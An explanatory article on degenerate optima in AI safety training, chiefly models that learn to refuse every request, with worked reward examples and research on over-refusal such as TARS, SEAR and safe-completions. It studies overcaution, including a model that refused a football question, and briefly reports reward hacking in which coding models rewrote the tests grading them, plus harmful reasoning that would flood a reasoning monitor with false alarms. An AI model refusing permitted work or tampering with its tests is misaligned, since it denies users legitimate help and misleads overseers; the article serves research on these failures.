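# Degenerate optima in safety training objectives and how researchers guard against them

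## What a degenerate optimum is and why safety objectives have them

A degenerate optimum is a solution that achieves the best possible score on an objective, or close to it, but fails the objective's purpose. The standard example in AI safety is a chatbot that refuses every request. It gets a perfect score on any measure that counts dangerous outputs, but it is useless. Similar failures occur elsewhere in safety work. A model trained never to state a falsehood can stay silent, and a model whose job is to find faults in another model's answers can give every answer the same verdict. Researchers have known about this problem for years. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that an assistant answering every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. It is harder to predict which objectives permit such a solution, or to work out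 afterwards why a particular training run ended in one.

### How training works, in brief

An objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ given a prompt $x$. A trivial policy ignores all or almost all of the prompt.

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, produces responses, each response receives a score, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score answers to mathematics problems by checking them, but no such program exists for qualities like tact or harmlessness. Developers therefore usually train a reward model, a second model fitted to human judgements, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that this number is at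 best a proxy for what users want.

Training of this sort normally starts from a model that already works, and many recipes add a KL penalty to discourage drift away from that model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the trained model's own responses, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting or "reference" model. Suppose the reference model refuses some harmless prompt 5% of the time, and training raises that to 100% without changing how the refusals are worded. The average for that prompt is then $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3. With $\beta = 0.001$, the setting that Kim, Tajwar and colleagues used in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), the penalty is only about 0.003 on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. Some recent recipes omit the penalty altogether, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward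 Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a popular reinforcement learning method that grades on a curve. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes an "advantage" for response $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Responses above the group's average become likelier and those below it less likely. Only differences within the group count, which will matter shortly.

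### Two policies and five ways to choose

Suppose a model is tested on 100 prompts, 50 harmful and 50 harmless. Safety is the share of harmful prompts on which the model gives no harmful content, and helpfulness is the share of harmless prompts that it answers usefully. Policy A refuses everything, so its safety is 1.00 and its helpfulness is 0. Policy B distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, with some errors. It gives harmful content on 2 of the harmful prompts and fails to answer 5 of the harmless ones usefully, so its safety is 0.96 and its helpfulness is 0.90. Almost anyone would prefer B, but whether an objective selects B depends on how it combines the two numbers.

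| Rule for choosing | Policy A | Policy B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 1.00 | 0.96 | A |
| Safety + 0.3 × helpfulness | 1.00 | 1.23 | B |
| Safety × helpfulness | 0 | 0.864 | B |
| Most helpful, with safety of at least 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | B |
| Most helpful, with safety of at least 0.99 | 0 | ruled out | A |

The weight of 0.3 is arbitrary, and the weight needed to avoid favouring refusal depends on how good the alternative is. B beats A at any weight above 0.04/0.90, or about 0.044, but a clumsier policy with a safety of 0.70 and a helpfulness of 0.50 beats A only at weights above 0.60. A fixed weight can therefore favour refusal early in training, when the model is clumsy, and favour B only later.

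The product has no weight to tune, and if A's helpfulness is zero, its score is zero however safe it is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward of this form that OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's version, though, multiplies the scores for each response separately and gives credit for a refusal that offers the user a constructive alternative.

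A constraint can rule out the degenerate optimum, but setting the limit too strictly can bring it back. On 50 harmful prompts, a limit of 0.95 allows two slips and a limit of 0.99 allows none. B makes two, so the stricter limit excludes it and leaves only the policy that refuses everything, at least until someone builds another model that never slips.

A flawless policy, with 1.00 on both counts, would only tie with the useless policy A on safety, so the safety score alone can't distinguish them. In practice, the training process determines which one the model learns, and refusing is much easier to learn.

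### Why an empty answer scores so well

Most safety objectives amount to a list of things that must not appear in the output, so an output with no content satisfies them.

Kim and colleagues point out that many different responses to a harmful prompt earn the full safety reward, whereas a mathematics problem usually has a single correct answer. A model asked for a Molotov cocktail recipe can apologise, remark on how sweet cocktails are, or return a blank. Their own safety reward gives exactly 1 to any answer whose harm score is below 0.1 in every category, so these responses can all score the same as a thoughtful reply that explains the danger and redirects the user.

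Refusal is also hard to improve on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers judged that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on prompts written to provoke harm, and that it takes little skill beyond recognising a harmful request. If that reply is the least harmful one available, more harmlessness data cannot teach the model a better one. Human raters can also build a preference for refusal into the labels. According to *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers rewarded Anthropic's earlier assistant for evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the assistant learned to be evasive.

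Software engineers met this problem decades ago and distinguish safety properties, which forbid something bad from ever happening, from liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. In *Session 9 Liveness*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gives the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that no two processes may be in their "critical sections" (stretches of code that only one process may run at a time) simultaneously. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies the rule trivially. The programming newsletter Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) states more generally that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Engineers therefore specify both kinds of property. A 1985 theorem supports this practice by showing that every property of a program's execution is a conjunction of a safety property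 and a liveness property.

The general version is slightly too strong. "Respond to every request within 100 milliseconds" is also a safety property, because a breach occurs at a definite moment, but a system that does nothing violates it. A prohibition can therefore rule out the useless system if it counts failing to act among the bad things.

That proviso matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools instead of only writing text. When the harm is in the text, withholding the text removes it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an agent that refuses can leave its user stranded. An agent that refuses based on surface cues can also let through a dangerous action that lacks them. The paper proposes replacing a single refuse-or-comply score with three conditions that an action must meet together: it must accomplish what the user intended, stay within the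 authority the user granted, and be free of instructions injected by an outsider. Under that definition policy A is not safe, because it never accomplishes anything, though an empty answer still gets the top score on a measure that considers only what the text contains.

### Three ways to end up with a useless model

A model can learn policy A, or something close to it, for three reasons, and a remedy for one does little to address the others.

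Sometimes a useless solution is the best one under the objective. If the objective measures only safety, no model can score higher than one that refuses every prompt. A longer training run or a stronger optimization method only makes this outcome more likely, so researchers have to change the objective itself. They can add a term, a constraint, or prompts on which a refusal scores badly.

In other runs the objective is sound, but training gets stuck at a degenerate solution. With the earlier weight of 0.3, B scores 1.23 and A scores 1.00. Suppose the model cannot yet tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it refuses any prompt with probability $q$ and otherwise complies in full. Its safety is $q$ and its helpfulness is $1 - q$, so its total score is $q + 0.3(1 - q)$, which rises steadily until $q = 1$. Until the model learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, training pushes it towards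 refusing everything, even though B would score higher. Any weight between 0.044 and 1 has the same effect.

Once a model refuses every prompt, GRPO cannot train it to help again. If every sampled response to a harmless prompt is a refusal with the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Raising the weight on helpfulness changes nothing while no sampled response is helpful. When the reward is 0 or 1 and each response succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $g$ responses contains only successes or only failures with probability $p^g + (1-p)^g$. If a model still helps on 1% of its attempts, all the responses in a group of eight will fail about 92% of the time.

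This happens in real training runs. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that at the worst point in training, 85% of groups carried no gradient and the policy was effectively frozen. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that the advantages collapsed completely in 28 to 45% of training batches, while loss and accuracy curves looked stable. Across 245 training configurations, the rate of collapse early in a run explained about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. These experiments all used mathematics problems, where the model gets stuck failing hard problems or passing easy ones. But the gradient vanishes whenever all the responses in a group receive the same reward, so the same result applies to a group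 of equally rewarded refusals.

He and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding invented reward values to a collapsed group when computing its mean and spread, so that the advantages of the real responses no longer vanish. They report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points. For a group of refusals that all score zero, the method would make each of those refusals less likely but give the model no information about what to write instead. Finer-grained scores may not help either. A reward model seldom returns exact ties, but GRPO divides by the group's spread, which makes tiny differences count as much as large ones, and the model may just learn which apology scores best. A model stuck on refusals needs to produce something else occasionally so that it has a difference to learn from. More varied sampling, worked examples or a different starting model can make that happen.

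The remaining case involves several learners at once. Suppose two models debate a question before a judge who has learned to ignore them and go by first impressions. The debaters gain nothing from offering evidence, so their messages may carry no information about the truth, and as long as they carry none, the judge is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, where "equilibrium" means that no player gains by changing alone. The same game may have a second equilibrium, in which the debaters bring evidence and the judge weighs it. Training any single player further does not move the game from the first equilibrium to the second, because each player is already responding as well as it can to the others. The designer has to change who moves first, what each player sees, or how each player is rewarded.

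Strictly speaking, a degenerate optimum is a useless solution that achieves the best possible value of the objective. A trapped model or a judge who ignores the debate may score well below that value. It is still convenient to use the term for these cases too, because in all of them the system's output barely depends on its input.

### Reward hacking and ordinary trade-offs

There are good reasons to treat policy A separately from other kinds of reward hacking. Many researchers would call it reward hacking, and Kim and colleagues use that label for a model that collapses into refusals. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts, without improving the intended outcome. A refusal that scores well because the objective doesn't measure some quality fits that definition, but the survey also warns against combining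 different mechanisms into a single rate.

Common examples of reward hacking include padding an answer because the reward model favours length, flattering the user, and gaming the tests that grade code, all of which appear in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). In these cases the score overstates the quality of the output, since the padded answer is no better and the code does not work. Policy A's safety score, by contrast, is accurate, and the problem is that there is no second score alongside it.

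Hacks can also take skill, unlike refusal, which any model can manage. In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models could tamper with the tests that graded them. They tried and failed at first, went back to solving the problems legitimately for a while, then returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded. The two failures also need different checks. Researchers can expose policy A at once with a handful of harmless prompts, if they think to try them, but they may not notice a rewritten test until they inspect what the model did to the files.

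Not every loss of usefulness is degenerate. A policy with a safety of 0.98 and a helpfulness of 0.80 refuses more often than B, but its output still depends on the prompt, and a developer could reasonably choose either. Kim and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing 10% to 90% harmful prompts and found an ordinary trade-off, in which models trained on a larger share were safer but refused more. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, ranges from an ordinary trade-off to a degenerate optimum. Lambert recalls early chat models that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is the routine way to stop a program. Such a model has a bad rule that relies too heavily on one word, but its output does depend on the prompt.

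Moving from B to A raises safety by 0.04 and lowers helpfulness by 0.90. Someone who valued safety more than 22.5 times as highly as helpfulness would knowingly choose A and would not consider it a failure, though they could also save money by not running a model at all.

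## How training on harmful prompts produces a model that refuses everything

Anthropic's assistants of 2022 drifted partway towards refusing everything. According to *Constitutional AI*, the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could give evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after a single objectionable query. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this partly to how the company collected its data. In conversations about helpfulness, crowdworkers picked the better reply at each turn, so the dialogue improved as it went on. In "red-teaming" conversations, where the workers tried to provoke harm, they picked the more harmful reply and the dialogue got worse. The researchers believed that this difference made it hard to train one model for both aims. In Constitutional AI, the method that followed,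 a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies according to a short list of written principles. The resulting assistant explained its objections instead of dodging the question. Crowdworkers preferred it, though by then Anthropic had told them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

Training on tens of thousands of helpfulness comparisons kept those assistants from refusing everything. In early runs of their recipe, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), Kim and colleagues trained a model without any harmless prompts, and it learned to refuse everything.

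### Harmful prompts and nothing else

TARS teaches a model to write out its reasoning about a request before it answers. Kim and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They first gave it a light round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. They used about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that the larger model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 1,000 harmful prompts. They then trained the model with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt. The final recipe uses three passes over 2,000 prompts.

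For harmful prompts, the reward comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that returns a harm score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as harassment and violence:

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_i s_i < 0.1 \\ 1 - \max_i s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it. A separate format check multiplies the score by 1 if the response correctly marks the start and end of its reasoning, and by 0 otherwise.

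When the model was trained only on harmful prompts, the reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter, whereas responses in mathematics training usually get longer as the model improves. The model then refused harmless questions too. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned briefly that the user might want to injure another player. It considered that the user might mean a video game but decided that instructions would still be risky, so it declined and invited the user to ask questions about football.

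The reward formula accounts for most of this. After the warm-up, the model refuses some of the time. A refusal reliably earns a reward of 1, while a fuller answer to a harmful prompt sometimes earns less, so GRPO makes refusals more likely. Long reasoning adds no reward because the classifier never scores it, and it may lower the reward, since a response that hits the 4,096-token limit before closing its reasoning fails the format check. Kim and colleagues found that the model settled on the shortest style of reasoning in its warm-up data. When that data included a few examples with no reasoning, the trained model stopped reasoning and answered the football question with a one-line apology.

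The training included no harmless prompts, so no update penalized a refusal. Once all eight responses to a prompt were refusals, GRPO provided no training signal for that prompt.

### Adding harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues fixed the problem by mixing in harmless prompts with a reward of their own. For these they used GRM, an open-source reward model for general response quality, and squashed its score into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. With $r_f$ for the format check, the full reward is

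$$r = r_f \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for harmful prompts} \\ \sigma(\text{GRM}(x, y)) & \text{for harmless prompts} \end{cases}$$

An apologetic refusal still gets the highest score on a harmful prompt, but it now scores badly on a harmless one, so the model has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart to do well on both.

Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. The other half came from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that look dangerous but aren't. Its creators had language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones. Kim and colleagues call these prompts "ambiguous". The five mixtures behind the trade-off described earlier each contained 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Increasing the harmful share also shortened the models' reasoning. Even at 90%, with only 200 harmless prompts, the model became cautious but did not refuse everything.

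Kim and colleagues trained a comparison model with the same rewards but without reasoning, varying the share of harmful prompts in its training data. They asked each version for a speech calling for the destruction of modern technology. The version trained on 10% harmful prompts objected, then wrote a speech about using technology responsibly. At 50%, the model refused but offered to help with a more constructive speech on the subject. At 90%, it gave a stock refusal that didn't mention technology. This is only one prompt, but the replies depended less on the user's request as the share of harmful prompts rose.

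The ablations, in which the researchers changed one ingredient at a time, help to show which parts of the recipe matter:

- Without the ambiguous prompts, the models refused more at a similar level of safety. Ordinary instructions alone evidently leave the model unsure about requests that merely sound dangerous.
- Scoring the harmful prompts with GRM instead of the safety classifier gave a similar trade-off curve, but one that covered a narrower range. A reward that also values helpfulness can therefore do much of the same work. Kim and colleagues preferred separate rewards because they let a developer push further towards safety when needed.
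- A heavier warm-up, with twice as many passes and a higher learning rate, also narrowed the range. The model's samples were less varied by the time reinforcement learning began, which left it less to explore.

Kim and colleagues used the same mixtures for supervised fine-tuning and for a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. With either method, changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on safety, so neither was a good substitute for reinforcement learning.

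Kim and colleagues found a different useless solution when they compared their results with another defence, circuit breaking. This method trains a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal activations, while a "retain" set of harmless prompts preserves its ordinary behaviour. The released circuit-breaker models had trained on XSTest, the set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that Kim and colleagues used to measure refusals, so they retrained two of the models without it. The one based on Llama 3 complied slightly less than before. The one based on Mistral complied far less because it had learned to output gibberish as a defence, which passes a safety test as easily as a refusal does because it contains nothing harmful. The released Mistral model had done much better on XSTest, but apparently because it had trained on those same prompts, and its good behaviour did not carry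 over to similar prompts that were missing from the retain set.

### Why refusal spreads

Refusal, on the other hand, carries over very well. Suppose a training step makes a refusal $r$ more likely on a harmful prompt $x$. The step changes the model's parameters $\theta$, which every other prompt shares. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the effect on another prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(r \mid x') \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(r \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(r \mid x)$$

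The dot product is large when the parameter changes that make the model refuse $x'$ are similar to those that make it refuse $x$. Training the model to refuse one prompt then also trains it to refuse the other, whether or not the other is harmful.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured a related quantity for the first token of the response, which largely decides whether the model refuses. They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. By this measure, toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound toxic were very similar from the start of training to the end. Standard fine-tuning taught the models to refuse but not to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The two larger models resisted over 90% of toxic prompts, but rejection rates on the toxic-sounding harmless ones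 passed 20%.

Some of the spread of refusal to harmless requests doesn't show up in the model's answers. Lu and colleagues also measured the total probability that the smallest model gave to a fixed list of refusals. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, this total rose to about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, although general response quality held up. Counting actual refusals would miss most of this increase.

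Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced the problem to the wording of the training prompts. A request for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers, for example, contains harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video" alongside the harmful deception. Fine-tuning associates all of it with refusal, and Xue and colleagues call the harmless part a refusal trigger. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt, then reword the result in three steps, each further from the original. A prompt about stealing papers from a filing cabinet became a question about retrieving them legally, and finally a general question about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

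They then tested how often models refused these harmless prompts:

| Model and harmless prompts | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Harmless examples given 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3, loosest rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |
| Llama 2, triggers | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 2, loosest rewording | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

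The Llama 3 model, an "uncensored" version that had rarely refused anything, refused nearly everything after training on refusals alone. This is the same failure as in TARS, but it came from imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Because the model refused so much, its middle column is little help in judging whether resemblance to the training prompts matters. The Llama 2 results are more informative, because refusals fell by a third as the wording became less similar to the training prompts. In a separate test on ordinary user queries, the ones Llama 2 rejected were also closer to the triggers in the model's internal representations than the ones it accepted.

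A model comes to refuse everything partly because prompts resemble each other and partly because refusals vary so little from one prompt to the next. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless prompts accounted for about 1% of responses. They then fine-tuned a model to answer harmful prompts with either one fixed refusal or one fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps and repeated them on harmful prompts it had never seen, so it learns a stock refusal as it would any other constant output. The fixed refusal also produced a gradient in the model's output layer about eight times as large as the gradient from safe answers written for each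 prompt.

It might seem that labelling the lookalikes correctly would settle the matter. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why a model can go on refusing them even so. For a harmless lookalike, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the correct, helpful answer. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients of the training loss for those two answers, and $\bar g$ the combined gradient from the harmful examples. One step on the harmful examples changes $m$ by about

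$$\Delta m \approx \eta \, (g_{\text{ref}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar g$$

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradients were more similar to $g_{\text{ref}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$, which makes the change positive when the gradients are similar in size. Each step on harmful data then makes the model more likely to refuse the lookalike, and training on the lookalike's correct label has to counteract this. Harmful examples have the stronger combined effect because their gradients mostly point in a few shared directions and add up, whereas gradients from harmless examples are more scattered and partly cancel out.

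### Choosing harmless examples that work

If this account is right, the kind of harmless data should matter more than the amount, and Xue and colleagues found a case where it did. They fine-tuned the uncensored Llama 3 on harmful prompts paired with refusals, together with either about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset or 248 harmless examples built from the triggers.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
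|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: ordinary user queries (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: hard lookalikes (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success: harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The small matched set restored almost all of the model's mathematical performance but lowered its safety by a few points. It helped much less with the hard lookalikes, most of which the model still refused. When Xue and colleagues instead built the small set's harmless examples from looser rewordings of the triggers, refusals on ordinary queries rose back to between 55% and 60%.

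Xue and colleagues' model surprisingly refused 96% of school mathematics problems even after training on 22,000 harmless examples. Lu and colleagues used much the same general data and saw nothing so drastic, but refusals made up only about 5% of their examples. Xue and colleagues instead set the balance between harmful and harmless losses with a separate weight, and they started from a model already stripped of its refusals. They also detected refusals by keyword, which can miscount. The comparison between their two datasets is more reliable than the absolute rates. It also held under reinforcement learning, but there the matched data reduced safety more, with attacks succeeding on 25.3% of SORRY-Bench prompts, against 8.2% with the general data.

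Lu and colleagues instead add a training stage before ordinary safety fine-tuning. This stage uses 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless prompts that sound toxic, and trains the model to separate its internal representations of the two groups while the later layers are frozen. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell from 95% to 94%. Adding the same 250 prompts to the fine-tuning data, with helpful answers, raised the share only to 53% and didn't improve Llama 3's result on that test. However, a judge model preferred the responses of Qwen2.5-7B trained with the extra stage to those of the ordinary safety-tuned version only 45.8% of the time, and Llama 3 lost several points on some knowledge tests. The 250 prompts came from XSTest, so the method's excellent scores on that benchmark are weak evidence of its effectiveness.

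Chen and colleagues identify the few directions that dominate the harmful gradients and remove those components from the gradients of the lookalikes, so that learning to answer a lookalike no longer moves the model along the refusal directions. They report up to 14% less over-refusal, in relative terms, than the next best method, with slightly improved safety. However, they don't change the harmful gradients, so the push in the formula for $\Delta m$ remains at every step. A second part of their method, which separates the representations much as Lu and colleagues do, has to counter it.

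Another option is to replace the fixed refusal with safe answers that explain what is wrong with each request. Zhang and colleagues trained models this way, which is similar to what Constitutional AI did in 2022. In one test with Mistral-7B, the share of harmful responses after safety training was 10.5% with these answers and 23.9% with a fixed refusal. They mainly wanted to know whether safety survives further training on unrelated data. After that training, the shares rose to 70.1% and 86.5%, so the gain was modest.

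### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

All these remedies change the data or the gradients. TARS also relies on reasoning to tell prompts apart, but its reward doesn't particularly encourage the model to think hard. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that the reasoning of safety-trained models often just endorses a decision already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models. The reasoning mostly stayed harmless, and when it did become harmful, the answer tended to follow. They propose that a model that can explore the harmful reading of a prompt and still return to a safe answer has less need to refuse whenever such a reading exists. The test prompts were all plainly harmful, so this link to over-refusal was a conjecture until they trained a model to reason this way.

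Their method, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), starts from the lightly fine-tuned TARS model and uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts it has two rewards that pull in opposite directions. With $M$ for the highest score from the Moderation API, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, they are

$$r_h(z) = \min(M(z),\, 0.3), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y)$$

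The model receives the first reward for harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and the second for a safe answer. On harmless prompts, the reward measures helpfulness and penalises refusals.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and applied the sum to the whole response. Answers to harmful prompts soon became about as safe as they could get. After that, only changes to the reasoning could still raise the reward, and the reasoning grew more and more harmful. The effect spread to harmless prompts, where the reasoning also became more harmful and the answers became less helpful. They next tried leaving out responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, so that training would not continue after the answers had saturated. The reasoning then became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. In the starting model, safe reasoning and safe answers go together, so an update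 that makes safe answers more likely also makes safe reasoning more likely.

A summed reward can hide differences between responses. If one response scores 0.3 for reasoning and 0.6 for its answer, and another scores 0 and 0.9, both total 0.9, so GRPO gets no training signal from comparing them. Scoring the segments separately lets training encourage the first response's better reasoning and the second's better answer. SEAR does this by computing one advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens, each relative to the group's average for that segment. It updates only on responses whose answer advantage is not zero. With this change, the reasoning became moderately more harmful and then levelled off, while the answers stayed safe.

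Kim and Kumar summarise safety and compliance in one number, the quadratic mean $\sqrt{(a^2 + b^2)/2}$, where $a$ is the share of attacks the model resists and $b$ is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answers.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 |
| Both rewards summed over the whole response | 0.910 |
| TARS, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |
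| Answer reward only (TARS reproduced on the same data) | 0.892 |

The quadratic mean is an odd choice for this problem because it favours lopsided models. Policy A, with perfect safety and no compliance, would score 0.71 and beat a model with 0.70 on both. This matters less at the top of the range. A score of 0.930 requires safety and compliance to be at least 0.85 each, while a score of 0.892 requires only 0.77. SEAR leads the answer-only version by 0.038, of which 0.020 comes from separate segments and 0.018 from the competing reward. Kim and Kumar averaged four runs for each 1.5-billion-parameter model in this comparison, since training with opposed rewards tends to oscillate.

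SEAR could have found a trivial solution by writing generic harmful filler and then refusing. Kim and Kumar checked for this by giving a judge model a piece of SEAR's reasoning and ten candidate prompts. The judge picked the right prompt every time, and it rated the reasoning about as relevant as that of TARS. The model had also learned to recover when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text from another model. Its answers then had an average safety score of 0.901 on one set of harmful prompts, against 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. The version with summed rewards scored 0.894, so most of that robustness doesn't depend on scoring the segments separately.

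Rewarding a model for harmful reasoning has drawbacks. In Kim and Kumar's printed example, the model reasons through a harmful plan before declining to help, so anyone who can read the reasoning gets some of the information the model refuses to give. A monitor that looks for harmful intentions in a model's reasoning would also raise constant false alarms. Kim and Kumar reply that they care mainly about the final answer, and they cap the reasoning reward at 0.3 so that the model gains nothing from going further. That is still three times the level at which TARS starts to deduct points from an answer, on the same classifier. The cap was also in force during the first failed run, but the reasoning still became far more harmful than necessary because the cap removes the reward for going further without adding a penalty. They suggest that other kinds of exploration might reduce over-refusal better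 than pursuing the most harmful path. Until someone finds one, a developer who uses this method would have to hide the reasoning or filter it as carefully as the answer.

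## Rewards, constraints and penalties that make useless answers costly

Harmless prompts kept TARS from refusing everything because refusals scored badly on them. Developers can also reduce the reward for empty answers to dangerous requests, limit how often the model may refuse, or penalize the model for drifting away from a version that still gave useful answers. To make a model forget something, they can choose a loss that stops rewarding further damage once the material is gone. The last four methods can all fail, often because a score or a coefficient is slightly off.

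### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Yuan and colleagues designed OpenAI's product reward to replace training in which the model judged the prompt and then either complied or refused. They show the weakness of that approach with two requests to the reasoning model o3 for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. o3 gave a complete answer to the request that read like an engineering exercise and a one-line refusal to the blunter one. Their method, safe-completion training, grades the response instead. One reward model gives response $i$ a safety score $s_i$, which falls with the severity of any policy violation, and another gives it a helpfulness score $h_i$. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

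$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting safe alternatives. A high score on either gives a high $h_i$. Before reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model three kinds of reply: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that redirects the user.

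Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores makes a bare "I can't help with that" nearly worthless if the helpfulness model scores it near zero. But the product doesn't give safety priority over helpfulness. Suppose that on some harmful prompt a curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a detailed answer that partly violates the policy scores 0.9 and 0.3. The refusal earns 0.10 and the violation earns 0.27, so training favours the violation until the model finds a safe reply that scores above 0.27. Credit for indirect help therefore matters for safety as well as usefulness, because it can allow a safe reply to score that high.

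To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the style of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe-completions but differs from o3 in many other ways. They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and sampled four answers per prompt from each model. A reasoning model then sorted the prompts by intent, with "dual-use" meaning that the purpose was unclear. It graded each answer pass or fail for safety and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

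| Intent | Matched pair: effect of safe-completions | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safety up 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, helpfulness up more than 1 point | Safety up 10 percentage points, more helpful |

The matched pair is the better evidence, since GPT-5 is a stronger model all round. In that pair, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. In general, the unsafe answers became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, against 42.7% of o3's. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the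 matched models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

Yuan and colleagues averaged the graded helpfulness scores only over answers judged safe. A model that gave full instructions for half of the malicious prompts and curtly refused the rest would average 1, the lowest possible score, because only its refusals would count. Some of the gap on malicious prompts could therefore come from this selection rather than from better answers. The outside reviewers' comparisons don't have this problem.

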